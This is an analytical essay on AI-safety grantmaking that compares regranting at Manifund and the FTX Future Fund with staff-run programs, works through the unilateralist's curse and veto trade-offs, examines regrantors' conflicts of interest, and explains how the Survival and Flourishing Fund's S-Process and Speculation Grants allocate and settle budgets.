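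| Manifund regrants | Regrantor, then staff | Under a week when needed | Regrantor's recommendation | Money in the grantee's account |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Staff | 5 days on average | Application | Decision |
| Transformative AI Fund | Staff | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Application | Response |
| Coefficient Giving's open calls | Staff | Within 3 months | Application | Decision |

The times are hard to compare because they are measured from different points. BlueDot's time starts when an applicant submits a form, while Manifund's starts only after a regrantor has found a project, considered it and decided to fund it. Becker had been nudging Long towards his experiments for months before that decision. Someone who posts a proposal on Manifund without knowing any regrantors may wait far longer than a week for one to take an interest.

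Manifund counted the days until the money reached the grantee's bank, whereas the other programs count only until they approve a grant or answer the applicant. At Open Philanthropy, legal checks and paperwork followed the decision. In 2023 the median time from the start of that stage to payment was 23 days for individuals, 25 for US nonprofits, 47 for international grantees and 52 for universities. If those medians still hold, an individual who waited the full three months for an answer could expect to wait about 23 more days for the money.

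The funders report their turnaround times differently. BlueDot gives an average, Coefficient Giving a maximum, and Manifund its fastest time. None of them states how long the slowest tenth of decisions take, which a grantee with rent due would want to know.

The time applicants spend also varies. Coefficient Giving now expects a typical investigation to take one to three months and around 20 hours of the grantee's time, compared with the 2 to 10 hours in Open Philanthropy's older description. Twenty hours is reasonable for a $2 million grant but a lot for a $5,000 one.

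### Fast decisions without regrantors

BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, runs its Rapid Grants with its own staff. In 2024 it reimbursed course participants and facilitators for project expenses and tried to reply within two working days, according to *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. Most of the early grants bought computing power or access to AI models, typically for a few hundred dollars. *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reported 77 grants, averaging about $650. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000, opened the program to events and other work, and said it might ask for a short call about requests above $5,000.

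According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, BlueDot had awarded 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million by late November 2026, an average of about $3,200, and the limit was $20,000 per grant. An application takes about 15 minutes. Successful applicants submit a claim, and BlueDot pays the whole sum after any required checks. Recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing the work or reaching the end of the grant period.

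BlueDot can decide quickly on small grants because a mistake wastes little money. It also favors people who have taken its courses, helped to run them or been active in the field, so staff may already know something about an applicant. Its larger grants take longer. Career Transition Grants, which generally start at $20,000, take 12 days on average, and Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 take about four weeks.

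Other staff-run funders have also moved quickly, so regranting isn't necessary for speed. Open Philanthropy said an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small, the project urgent or the grantee well known to it. The Future Fund's staff decided on a large majority of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call within about two weeks. Small sums, familiar applicants and few required signatures can all shorten approval.

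Regranting took the Future Fund's staff less than half as much time per dollar as its open call. One reader of the fund's June update asked whether this comparison counted regrantors' own hours. If it didn't, some of the saving was work that regrantors had taken over. Chen guessed that Becker spent 64 hours giving away $51,000, which suggests that regrantors' work was not trivial.

Regrantors can also find people who have not applied for funding, as Leach's case shows. He had not applied to anyone when the regrantor read his paper, so even an instant decision on applications would not have helped him. BlueDot's staff have also encouraged promising people to apply, but they can approach only people they have heard of. A group of regrantors can find more promising people if its members have different contacts.

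### One enthusiast is enough

A regrantor who is free to fund overlooked projects on their own judgment can also fund harmful ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and all members want what is best for everyone. If each member acts on personal judgment, the group will take harmful actions too often, because the most optimistic member decides for all. The paper's historical examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who expected them to do little harm.

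In their model, each of N people estimates a project's value. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Each person goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that all N people judge it correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one funds it is:

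1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 20 regrantors independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that none of them funds it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 64%.

The same formula shows why regranting is appealing. Suppose a project is good but so unusual that each regrantor has only a 10% chance of recognizing its value. The chance that at least one of 20 regrantors funds it is 88%. If the same 20 people had to decide by majority vote, they would almost never fund either project.

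Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. As a group grows, its members' average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while their highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Committees like the Long-Term Future Fund used the average, whereas in regranting the decision depends on the highest estimate.

The danger depends on how harmful the project is. If errors follow a bell curve, a regrantor has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one when its harm is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the errors (how far estimates typically stray from the truth). At three times the standard deviation, a single regrantor would make this mistake about once in 740 cases, and the chance that at least one of 20 would make it is less than 3%. The curse is therefore strongest for moderately harmful projects, and for very harmful ones whose effects are hard to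 judge. It concerns grants that leave the world worse off than if the money had not been spent, rather than ordinary failed grants, which only waste money and which hits-based funders accept.

Two of the assumptions behind the 64% figure make it too high for most real programs. The first is that all 20 regrantors consider the project, but few part-timers look at everything. If only five consider it, the chance of a harmful grant falls to 23%, and the chance that someone funds the overlooked good project falls to 41%. The second is that regrantors' errors are independent, which is unlikely because many know the same people and read one another's reasons. When they tend to make the same mistakes, 20 regrantors are in effect a smaller group. A host that recruits people with different contacts, as Manifund wants to, is more likely to fund both harmful projects and overlooked good ones.

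Applicants can raise the risk of a harmful project being funded by asking one regrantor after another until someone agrees. Ryan Carey, commenting on the Future Fund's June update, warned that a public list of regrantors would make the system easy to game and expose it to individuals funding harmful projects. Manifund publishes its list of regrantors, but it also publishes its grants, and others can object to them.

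Bostrom and colleagues concluded that people in this position should act alone less often, but they conceded that history does not clearly support them, because many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They suggested that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it did good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their concession to argue against them. For regranting, the historical argument matters less than whether a host can stop harmful grants without also blocking the unusual good ones.

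### What a veto can fix

A veto can achieve this if staff recognize harm more often than they mistake good projects for harmful ones. Suppose they stop 80% of harmful projects and 10% of good ones. In the example with 20 regrantors, the harmful project's chance of funding falls from 64% to 13%, while the good project's chance falls from 88% to 79%. These error rates are invented, and no host has measured its own. Beckstead and colleagues reported seeing few proposals they considered harmful or inappropriate.

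The calculation also explains why neither host checks whether a project is the best use of the money. If staff also had to be convinced of a good project's merit, and had the same 10% chance of recognizing it as each regrantor, the project's chance of being funded would fall from 88% to about 9%, restoring the obstacle that regranting was meant to remove.

Even a check limited to harm can block too many good projects when any one of several reviewers can veto a grant. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. If five reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, they will block it 23% of the time. The Future Fund's sequence of reviewers carried some of this risk, although Beckstead wrote that staff usually found a way to make a good grant safer. The fund also acknowledged that it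 might have turned down worthwhile projects when it was unsure about the downsides.

How well a veto works depends on whether the reviewer can recognize a problem. A lawyer can spot an illegal payment in a proposal, but judging whether a technical project could do damage takes expertise, and the regrantor often knows more about the subject than the host does. The Future Fund regularly consulted more than a dozen outside advisers. Manifund's small staff is better able to catch legal problems and obvious abuses than subtle harm.

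Regrantors can reduce the risk themselves by asking for stronger evidence when many others could fund the same project. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the best rule for two people is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and for four people the threshold rises to 1. But a regrantor who follows this rule also turns down more unusual good projects. Asking colleagues who disagree would probably sacrifice fewer of these projects, since they may know of a specific danger. Manifund's public proposals make this easy if critics comment before the money goes out.

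The Survival and Flourishing Fund consulted more formally in its 2026 round, asking a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Panel members could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but they could not block a grant, so the most pessimistic member could not decide the outcome alone.

A host's veto also covers only its own money. An applicant Manifund rejects can try another funder, and the curse then applies to the group of funders as it did to the group of regrantors. Fast payment makes mistakes harder to correct. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid him an earlier Speculation Grant.

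## Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Manifund named its regrantors, but the FTX Future Fund kept its list private. In 2022 the Future Fund put many of its regrants on a public web page without saying whose judgment it had relied on for each one. When a reader of the launch announcement asked whether it would name its regrantors, the fund replied that it was not planning to publish the list "for now".

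In 2023, Manifund decided to publish each grant's regrantor, recipient, project description and amount, along with the regrantor's reasons. It wanted outsiders to comment on grants, regrantors to answer for them, and donors to check regrantors' records. The reasons are sometimes missing. For example, five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, but in its public index Manifund quotes only three of them and lists just the amounts for the other two.

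### The dispute over a public list

One commenter on the Future Fund's June 2022 update wanted to look up the email address of every regrantor interested in a given subject. Another guessed that the fund kept its list of regrantors private because applicants would overwhelm them, when their job was to act on what they already knew.

One commenter feared that applicants would game a public list of regrantors, for example by reading a regrantor's entire blog to write the proposal that person would find hardest to refuse. The commenter also worried about regrantors' private lives, because friends and colleagues in effective altruism are often the same people, and a known regrantor might suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. A former grantmaker had told the commenter that flattery was one reason they left the job. Someone else objected that people already court anyone who can offer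 jobs, advice or prestige. The commenter thought money was probably worse, because listening to applicants is part of a grantmaker's job.

The commenter accepted that secrecy also has drawbacks. Regrantors can favor their friends without anyone noticing, and people may waste effort socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting a funder. These drawbacks seemed smaller to the commenter, partly because the fund's open call had let people without connections apply. But the fund had just announced that it would not run another open call in the next couple of months. Until the next one, an applicant who knew no regrantors had little chance of reaching one. Another reader advised such people to try the Long-Term Future Fund, whose advisers could judge a wider range of proposals than many individual regrantors could.

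The commenters considered two compromises. The reader who had asked for the list suggested checking that people were serious before giving them access, but doubted that this was realistic. The commenter who feared flattery proposed that regrantors publish anonymous posts describing what they wanted to fund, each with an application form attached. The anonymous posts are the better idea because they would let strangers apply without knowing whom to flatter, and would take the host almost no work. But outsiders still could not tell whether a regrantor had funded a friend. A host could deal with that by naming regrantors once their pots had expired, at least those who were not getting new ones.

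Manifund's experience supports part of the warning about publicity. In November 2026, a notice on Neel Nanda's Manifund profile explained that a moderator had removed a comment because Manifund had asked people not to request donations on regrantors' profiles. In a nearby comment, a stranger thanks Nanda for his contributions to open science. The thanks may be sincere, but a public regrantor has more reason than other researchers to question whether they are. Neither comment shows that solicitation has changed where the money goes. Proposals written to please one regrantor would be hard to detect, because honest applicants also use regrantors' published interests to find the right person.

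Some regrantors invite applications under their own names. Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, listed on his Manifund profile the kinds of proposals he wanted. They included funding for doctoral students, an advisory service to help them choose supervisors, and community spaces outside San Francisco and London. His list serves the same purpose as the anonymous post with a form, but readers know who wrote it.

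Publicity also affects the people who receive grants. One of Manifund's early pages concerned somebody's medical expenses, and a commenter on the 2023 launch thought such information should eventually be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that the harm depends on the applicant's name, because a grant page may stay among the first search results for a rare name for years, but would be hard to find among the thousands of results for "John Smith". Applicants with rare names would therefore have more reason not to apply, whatever the merit of their projects. Chen replied that he would ideally make almost everything public except dangerous information such as bomb-making techniques, though he saw about a 30% chance of changing course within a year. In the meantime, Manifund recommended that people with sensitive projects apply to other funders.

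Disclosure can also hurt regrantors. Criticism of the $50,000 pot given to Rachel Weinberg, a young volunteer and the wife of a founder, raised a fair question about that relationship, but did so by publicly going through her education and work history. Some readers found this needlessly harsh. One rewrote the criticism as a question about how Manifund had chosen its regrantors and why she was among them, and thought that the anonymous donor was the person entitled to object. Under the Future Fund's design, outsiders would not have known enough to raise the question.

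### Ties between regrantors and grantees

A conflict of interest exists when a grantmaker has a personal or professional stake in a grant apart from the donor's aims. A conflict does not show that the grant was bad. Hosts choose regrantors for their private knowledge, which often comes from personal or professional ties. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had mentored the researcher Jesse Hoogland before funding his new research group, Timaeus. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's 2025 review of its own grants, describes this as an ideal case because donors could benefit from what Hubinger had learned about Hoogland.

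Manifund's regrantors explain their grants on a form that has a field for conflicts of interest. They have declared quite different kinds of ties, either in that field or in the explanation itself.

| Regrantor | Project | Amount | What the regrantor declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | He would help advise the project |
| Dan Hendrycks | AI Frontiers | $250,000 | He would be advising the project |
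| Ryan Kidd | Timaeus | $20,000 | Hoogland had been a scholar at MATS |
| Ryan Kidd | Catalyze Impact | $15,000 | He was an unpaid adviser and had two other connections |
| Lauren Mangla | Lightcone Infrastructure | $50,000 | Her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects |

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organization. The first of his two grants supported a plan to test AI models for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers, and to remove that knowledge. Alexander Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, an undergraduate there, led the work. They had estimated that the dataset would cost $280,000, and Hendrycks had reviewed their budget. Weinberg approved the project for Manifund but reduced the grant to $190,000, because that was all the regrantors' fund had left.

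Hendrycks is also an author of the resulting paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). His name comes last, which in machine learning papers usually indicates a senior researcher. On the grant page, Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, he disclosed that he would help advise the project but did not mention authorship. Advisers on such projects often become authors, so a reader who knew the field could have expected this, but a donor from outside it might not have. According to the page, the money was for consultants and contractors who would collect the data, so as far as the public record shows, Hendrycks's stake was in the project's success and the credit for it. When Weinberg approved the grant, she addressed the project's fit with Manifund's scope and the available money but did not comment on the tie Hendrycks had declared.

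The second grant went to a CAIS platform for articles on AI safety, which launched as AI Frontiers. Hendrycks said in his explanation of the grant, in Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, that he would be advising the project, and he later became its editor-in-chief. Richardson admired the articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money, but questioned whether it was a good use of regranting. Donors who value Hendrycks's own projects can give to CAIS directly, while those who give him money to regrant presumably want him to use his ability to find and judge other people's work, which this grant did not do. Richardson thought grants to projects that regrantors were involved in deserved "some extra skepticism", but did not want to forbid them.

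Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion among the poor fits. He told Manifund that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that the WMDP grant would have been a better example, because it was similar and there had been more time to see its results. He has a point about judging grants by results, but Richardson's objection would apply even if AI Frontiers did very well. In 2026 Manifund listed Hendrycks among the people it would like to reappoint and cited both grants in his favor.

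Kidd's declarations show how much Manifund relies on each regrantor to decide what counts as a conflict. When he funded Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to it and that one of its founders had been a scholar at MATS. He also expected many of its future participants to come from MATS, and noted that funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved. Catalyze also wanted to use a London office that he had co-founded. Earlier, when he funded Timaeus, he disclosed that Hoogland had been a MATS scholar but wrote that he did not consider this a conflict. His later argument about alumni applies to Hoogland too, whose success would also reflect well on MATS. Readers can compare the two cases only because he disclosed the MATS connection both times.

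Kidd identified a less obvious conflict when he funded a study of the impact of AI safety organizations. He regularly funds such organizations as a regrantor, and he thought their success would probably affect whether he remained one, so a study that found they had achieved little could count against him. He paid only part of the cost so that other donors could contribute, and he asked the researcher to publish the key results in a database where others could spot discrepancies. Every regrantor whose next budget depends on past grants has the same interest in a favorable evaluation, as does the host, which relies on the record of those grants to raise money.

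### People with more than one role

Manifund often appoints people it has funded to be regrantors. Ethan Perez of Anthropic has been both a grantee and a regrantor. Manifund named Tamay Besiroglu of the forecasting group Epoch AI and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the 2025 regrantors who had started out as grantees. Its 2026 list includes Oliver Habryka, whose organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, had received $135,000 from four regrantors in the previous cycle.

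With such appointments, a regrantor might fund someone who could later return the favor from their own regranting budget, or avoid criticizing someone who might, even without an explicit bargain. When two people have funded each other, there is reason to read their explanations more carefully. Manifund's public index makes it possible for outsiders to find such pairs, whereas under the Future Fund's rules only staff could look for them.

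Some regrantors have also worked for the host. Weinberg was an engineer at Manifund and a regrantor, and she approved the WMDP grant. Manifund's 2026 list of regrantors, which includes her again, discloses her marriage to Chen, who is also a regrantor. In 2025 Chen gave $10,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, and began his comment with "Excited to approve this project, and contribute a bit of funding myself!" He was acting both for the host and as a regrantor. Nothing suggests that this grant needed closer scrutiny, but his approval was not an independent check on his own contribution. When questioned in 2023, Chen answered that staff make the grants at every effective altruist grantmaking organization. He is right that the practice is common, but regranting hosts present their approval as a review of someone else's decision.

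Manifund does not appear to have published a separate policy on conflicts of interest. Its form has a field for them, and it says it intends to apply a stricter standard when regrantors fund projects they are involved in, but it does not say what that standard requires. Coefficient Giving has a written policy for all its staff and publishes a summary. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* states that many staff members have close ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and that these ties provide useful information as well as creating conflicts.

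Manifund could make its standard more definite without losing much speed. It could name the kinds of ties that regrantors must always declare. When a regrantor has declared a tie, it could require someone with no stake in the project to approve any grant above a certain size. These rules would probably have changed little about Kidd's grants, since he already disclosed so much, but they would matter more for a regrantor who disclosed less.

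### What public reasons do for other funders

Publishing a grant can bring a project to the attention of funders who had not heard of it. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his overview of AI safety research. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 between them. Chen then mentioned the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matt Putz, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, learned about it. According to Richardson, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. In a 2026 appeal to self-funded regrantors, Manifund credited Open Philanthropy with funding "the rest", which overstates its share. The post was useful to Putz whether or not he trusted anyone's opinion of Leech, because it told him that the project existed and needed money.

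Regrantors can also use their stated reasons to explain why a project lacks money. A funder who sees that nobody else has supported a proposal may suspect that others found a problem with it. Nanda addressed this when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He wrote that the existing funding system had missed it, so other donors did not need to treat its lack of support as a sign of a problem. Regrantors sometimes also explain why a project should seek money elsewhere. Kidd told one applicant with a promising commercial product that venture capital firms ought to fund it.

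A regrantor's public endorsement is less useful to other funders when it comes without reasons. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner regranted $200,000 to Epoch AI to test a new benchmark, but the proposal included very little detail because the work was confidential. Richardson could not tell whether the benchmark might speed up the development of more capable AI, or who would own it. Other funders could see that Aschenbrenner approved but had almost nothing to evaluate for themselves. His endorsement was also less informative because Epoch already had large funders, and public endorsements are most informative when the grantee is unknown.

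In 2023, Timaeus was an unknown group planning to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Its application, published by Manifund, reported no other secured funding, and similar requests were pending with Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus eventually received $143,200 from four regrantors, with the largest share from Hubinger, and named all four when it introduced itself publicly. Hoogland later told Manifund that public support had helped build credibility, and that he was "pretty sure" it had played a significant role in later funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

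His account is plausible but not independent evidence, since he was praising a funder in that funder's own newsletter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators would know better what persuaded them. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway.

### When four endorsements are fewer than four

Two of the four regrantors, Kidd and Weinberg, contributed partly because Hubinger already had. Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement and recent grant, and admitted that he did not fully understand the research direction after reading several posts and watching several talks. But he also had some firsthand knowledge of the people involved. He had seen Hoogland respond well to criticism at MATS, and had met Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who would lead much of the research. The group had told him that it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant.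 Since a paper would cost about $40,000, he paid for half of one and invited other regrantors to pay for the rest.

Multiple endorsements are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all proposals are good, and that a regrantor who judges alone funds 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. A proposal with one backer then has a 75% chance of being good, because regrantors are three times as likely to fund a good proposal as a poor one. Each additional independent backer triples the odds, so four backers bring them to 81 to 1, or a chance of about 99%. If the other three simply follow the first, the chance remains 75%, and a later funder who treats the four endorsements as separate judgments would be far too confident.

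Kidd's and Hubinger's judgments of Timaeus were only partly independent. Kidd added some observations of his own, but both men knew Hoogland through MATS, so their views overlapped even where neither was copying the other. Richardson regarded support from several regrantors as further evidence that a proposal was worth funding, which is true to the extent that each regrantor has learned something the others did not know.

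Other grants show the same dependence. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, relied partly on positive references from several people he trusted when he gave $40,000 to research on how AI systems might coordinate without communicating. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, but said he did not know how to evaluate the more speculative research it supported and would rather defer to experts. These regrantors told readers where their confidence came from, so another funder can go to the original source instead of counting the same opinion twice. Timaeus gave only names in its launch post, which is not enough for a funder to do this.

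A grant that follows someone else's endorsement can still be a sensible use of money. Kidd's $20,000 could help Timaeus hire a researcher sooner, whether or not the grant gave other funders new information. Regrantors who want their support to count as separate evidence could write down their own assessment before reading anyone else's, then publish it along with whatever changed their minds.

Regrantors can also hold back when they know that others like a project. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should fund them. A regrantor's failure to give is therefore weak evidence of doubt, and a later funder could misread it as easily as a list of four names.

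## Speculation Grants: budgets that change with results

The "game of chicken" that Chen described over Timaeus can happen whenever several people with separate budgets like the same project. Each would rather somebody else paid, so their own money could go further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process avoids this by splitting the cost among the evaluators who want a project funded. The same valuations determine how much each person who makes the fund's Speculation Grants can give away next time.

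### How the S-Process divides money

An evaluator draws a value curve for each applicant, usually by setting three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money stops being useful, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. Suppose an evaluator values an applicant's first dollar at 1 and thinks money stops being useful at $100,000. If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar has fallen to 0.6 once the applicant has $40,000. A second applicant whose first dollar is worth 0.6 is then equally attractive, and the evaluator's money starts going to both.

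With two evaluators, the curves overlap. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100,000 each. Both want to give X $60,000 first, which is the most either thinks it can use. Ann's next choice is Y, and Ben's is Z. If they acted separately, X would receive $120,000. The S-Process refunds $30,000 to each, which they spend on their next choices.

| Project | From Ann | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
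| Y | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Z | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The software can reach the same result by letting Ann and Ben take turns giving $1,000 at a time. Either way, Ann can support X without having to guess what Ben will do.

Ann could still gain by lying. If she pretended that X was worthless, Ben would pay the whole $60,000, and she could give Y $100,000 while Z got only $40,000. thezvi concedes that people can game the method somewhat, but argues that others would notice. Evaluators can read one another's notes, so Ann would have to explain why she saw no value in a project that everyone else liked.

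In a real round, Ann and Ben would not know their budgets in advance. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he wants to rely on each, and can adjust the final grants. His choices strongly affect these budgets. In the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, three evaluators on a track about freedom directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. Three other evaluators on a track about fairness directed $1.8 million, and six on the main track directed $14.97 million.

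The fund also averaged everyone's curves to create a simulated evaluator, which it used to allocate another $3.58 million. The rest of the $34.33 million went to the projects that individual evaluators were most enthusiastic about. Of the 88 recommendations on the public list, 33 had support from only one of the three tracks. An unusual project therefore has a better chance than it would with a committee that averages its scores.

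### Who the Speculators are and how to reach them

Speculation Grants are for applicants who cannot wait the six to eight months that a full round takes. Volunteers called Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, approve the grants. Each Speculator has a budget, typically $400,000, and can approve a grant without asking the others, though the fund expects Speculators to tell one another their decisions.

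*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund last updated in February 2025, lists the 18 of about 40 Speculators who had agreed to be named. They include Zvi Mowshowitz; Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI; and Oliver Habryka, who designed the program with the researcher Andrew Critch. Several provide email addresses, but applicants do not need to know a Speculator. The fund's ordinary application form goes to the Speculators and is also considered in the next round.

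Applicants must be charities, companies or projects with a fiscal sponsor. An independent researcher needs an agreement with a sponsor before applying, whereas Manifund can pay individuals directly.

A Speculator may contact an applicant and approve a grant within a week, but there is no deadline for a response. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants who need money quickly must supply more information than many other fast programs require, because evaluators in the full round use the same form.

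### How an impact future settles

When a Speculator approves a grant, the fund subtracts the amount from the Speculator's budget and records an "impact future", a note that the budget will later rise by an amount that depends on how the next round's evaluators judge the grant. The Speculator receives no money. The budget is an entry in the fund's spreadsheet that represents how far the fund plans to follow that person's suggestions.

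The fund illustrates this with a hypothetical Speculator, Alice, who has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, also hypothetical, leaving her with $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators' curves give the value of the institute's first $50,000 on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth $1. Suppose that value is $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

Tallinn then decides how much to add to all the Speculators' budgets together. The fund divides this sum in proportion to the value of their grants:

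Alice's settlement = value of her grant × (total to be added ÷ total value of all the grants)

In the fund's example, the ratio in brackets is 3. Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000. The fund gives no figures for a grant that the evaluators reject, but readers can calculate them from the formula.

| | Evaluators endorse the grant | Evaluators see no value in it |
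|---|---|---|
| Alice's starting budget | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| After the $50,000 grant | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Value the evaluators give the grant | $33,000 | $0 |
| Settlement | $99,000 | $0 |
| Alice's new budget | $249,000 | $150,000 |

Alice would break even if the evaluators valued her grant at $16,667, a third of what the best possible use of $50,000 would be worth. At this ratio, she can make grants that the evaluators consider fairly ordinary without losing budget.

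The ratio also depends on the other Speculators. If Tallinn adds $300,000 and all the grants together are worth $100,000, the ratio is 3. If the others had chosen better and the total value were $150,000, the ratio would fall to 2. Alice's grant would then settle at $66,000, and she would end up with $216,000 for the same decision.

The institute keeps its $50,000 in either case. If the evaluators recommend $200,000 in total, it gets another $150,000. If they recommend $30,000, it gets nothing more. The fund has applied a similar deduction to Lightspeed Grants, where Speculation Grants it had already paid covered part of what Lightspeed's evaluators recommended.

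Some Speculators also serve as evaluators. When the fund settles their grants, it excludes their valuations from the calculation so that they cannot judge their own decisions.

### From $4 million to $20 million

The program started in 2022 with about 20 Speculators and $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. That is an average of $200,000 each, the amount that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson received. When the fund described the program on the Effective Altruism Forum, there were still about 20 Speculators, but their combined budget had grown to about $10 million, or $500,000 each on average. By February 2025, there were about 40 Speculators with roughly $20 million, so the average budget was about the same.

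This growth shows that Tallinn wanted to keep funding the program. It is only weak evidence that the grants did well, because he chooses how much to add in each round, and the formula only divides that sum among the Speculators.

The early grants went to a wide range of causes. The fund published 24 of them, worth about $1.7 million, including $340,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund and $20,000 for a Cave Exploration Society. Eight grants totaling $190,000 went to education projects, mostly in mathematics, such as a math circle in Oregon and a foundation in Ghana. The list does not name the Speculator behind each grant, but these eight would have used nearly all of a budget the size of Aaronson's.

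The fund warned that these grants might not match its own long-term vision. It also tells Speculators that they may spend their budgets on things the S-Process is unlikely to value. A Speculator who cares about math education can therefore support it, but will have less to give later. The size of future budgets doesn't influence a Speculator who wants to make one set of grants and then stop.

### The fast grant as a filter for the slow one

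Speculation Grants began as a way to fund applicants without making them wait for a full round, but they now also largely determine which applications are considered in a round. In 2026, a Speculation Grant guaranteed that the evaluators would consider an application, and more than 95% of the applications they had evaluated in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can add an application without one, but the fund says this is rare.

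One Speculator's approval, even for a small sum, is enough to admit an applicant to the round. In 2025 The Future Society received a Speculation Grant of $10,000 and a total recommendation of $336,000. PIBBSS received a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a recommendation of just over $1 million. Half of the Speculation Grants on the 2025 list were for $40,000 or less. For many established organizations, getting into the round was probably more valuable than getting the grant money quickly.

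The timing of recent grants is further evidence of this. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on April 22, and Speculators had until May 6 to admit applicants. They approved more than $8 million in April and May. An applicant who urgently needed funding the previous November might reasonably have hoped to hear sooner, but Speculators have some reason to wait until the deadline, when all the competing applications are in.

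In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach, an evaluator in that round, complained that applicants had to explain why they needed money quickly, even if they didn't need it quickly. Ethan, who runs the company that operates the fund, replied that the question was optional and part of the same form. He also said that proposals had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. The fund needs to reduce the evaluators' reading, and letting about 40 people choose keeps in more unusual applications than a single screener would. But an applicant whom all 40 overlook will usually miss the full round too.

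The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* told Speculators not to change their grantmaking much because of this second role. This advice is questionable, because someone deciding whether a project deserves $200,000 immediately should be stricter than someone deciding whether twelve evaluators should look at it. A Speculator can handle both decisions by making a large grant in the first case and a token one in the second. Grants on the 2025 list range from $10,000 to $520,000, which suggests that many do this.

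### How often the later round agreed

The 2025 list shows each organization's Speculation Grant beside the evaluators' later recommendation. For 75 of the 82 recommended organizations that had received a Speculation Grant, the evaluators recommended at least as much as the Speculators had given. They recommended less for the other seven.

| Organization | Speculation Grant | Total later recommended |
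|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The differences add up to $590,000, about 8% of the $7.67 million in Speculation Grants on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the same figure for money paid beyond its recommendations.

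But the figure leaves out applicants who received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation. The round had about 120 proposals, and the list has 88. Nearly all the proposals had Speculation Grants, so roughly 30 grants probably went to projects that the evaluators then declined to support. If these averaged $40,000, the median for the successful projects, they would add about $1.2 million. The share of money that the later round did not endorse would then be about a fifth. This is a rough estimate because the fund says its list contains most of the recommendations, not all.

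A fifth is acceptable for a program meant to take chances. It is also where Speculators most clearly change the total that projects receive. A Speculation Grant increases a project's total from the fund only when the evaluators would have paid less than the grant; otherwise it just provides the money sooner. A Speculator who never disagreed with the evaluators would be useful only for speed and for getting applicants into the round.

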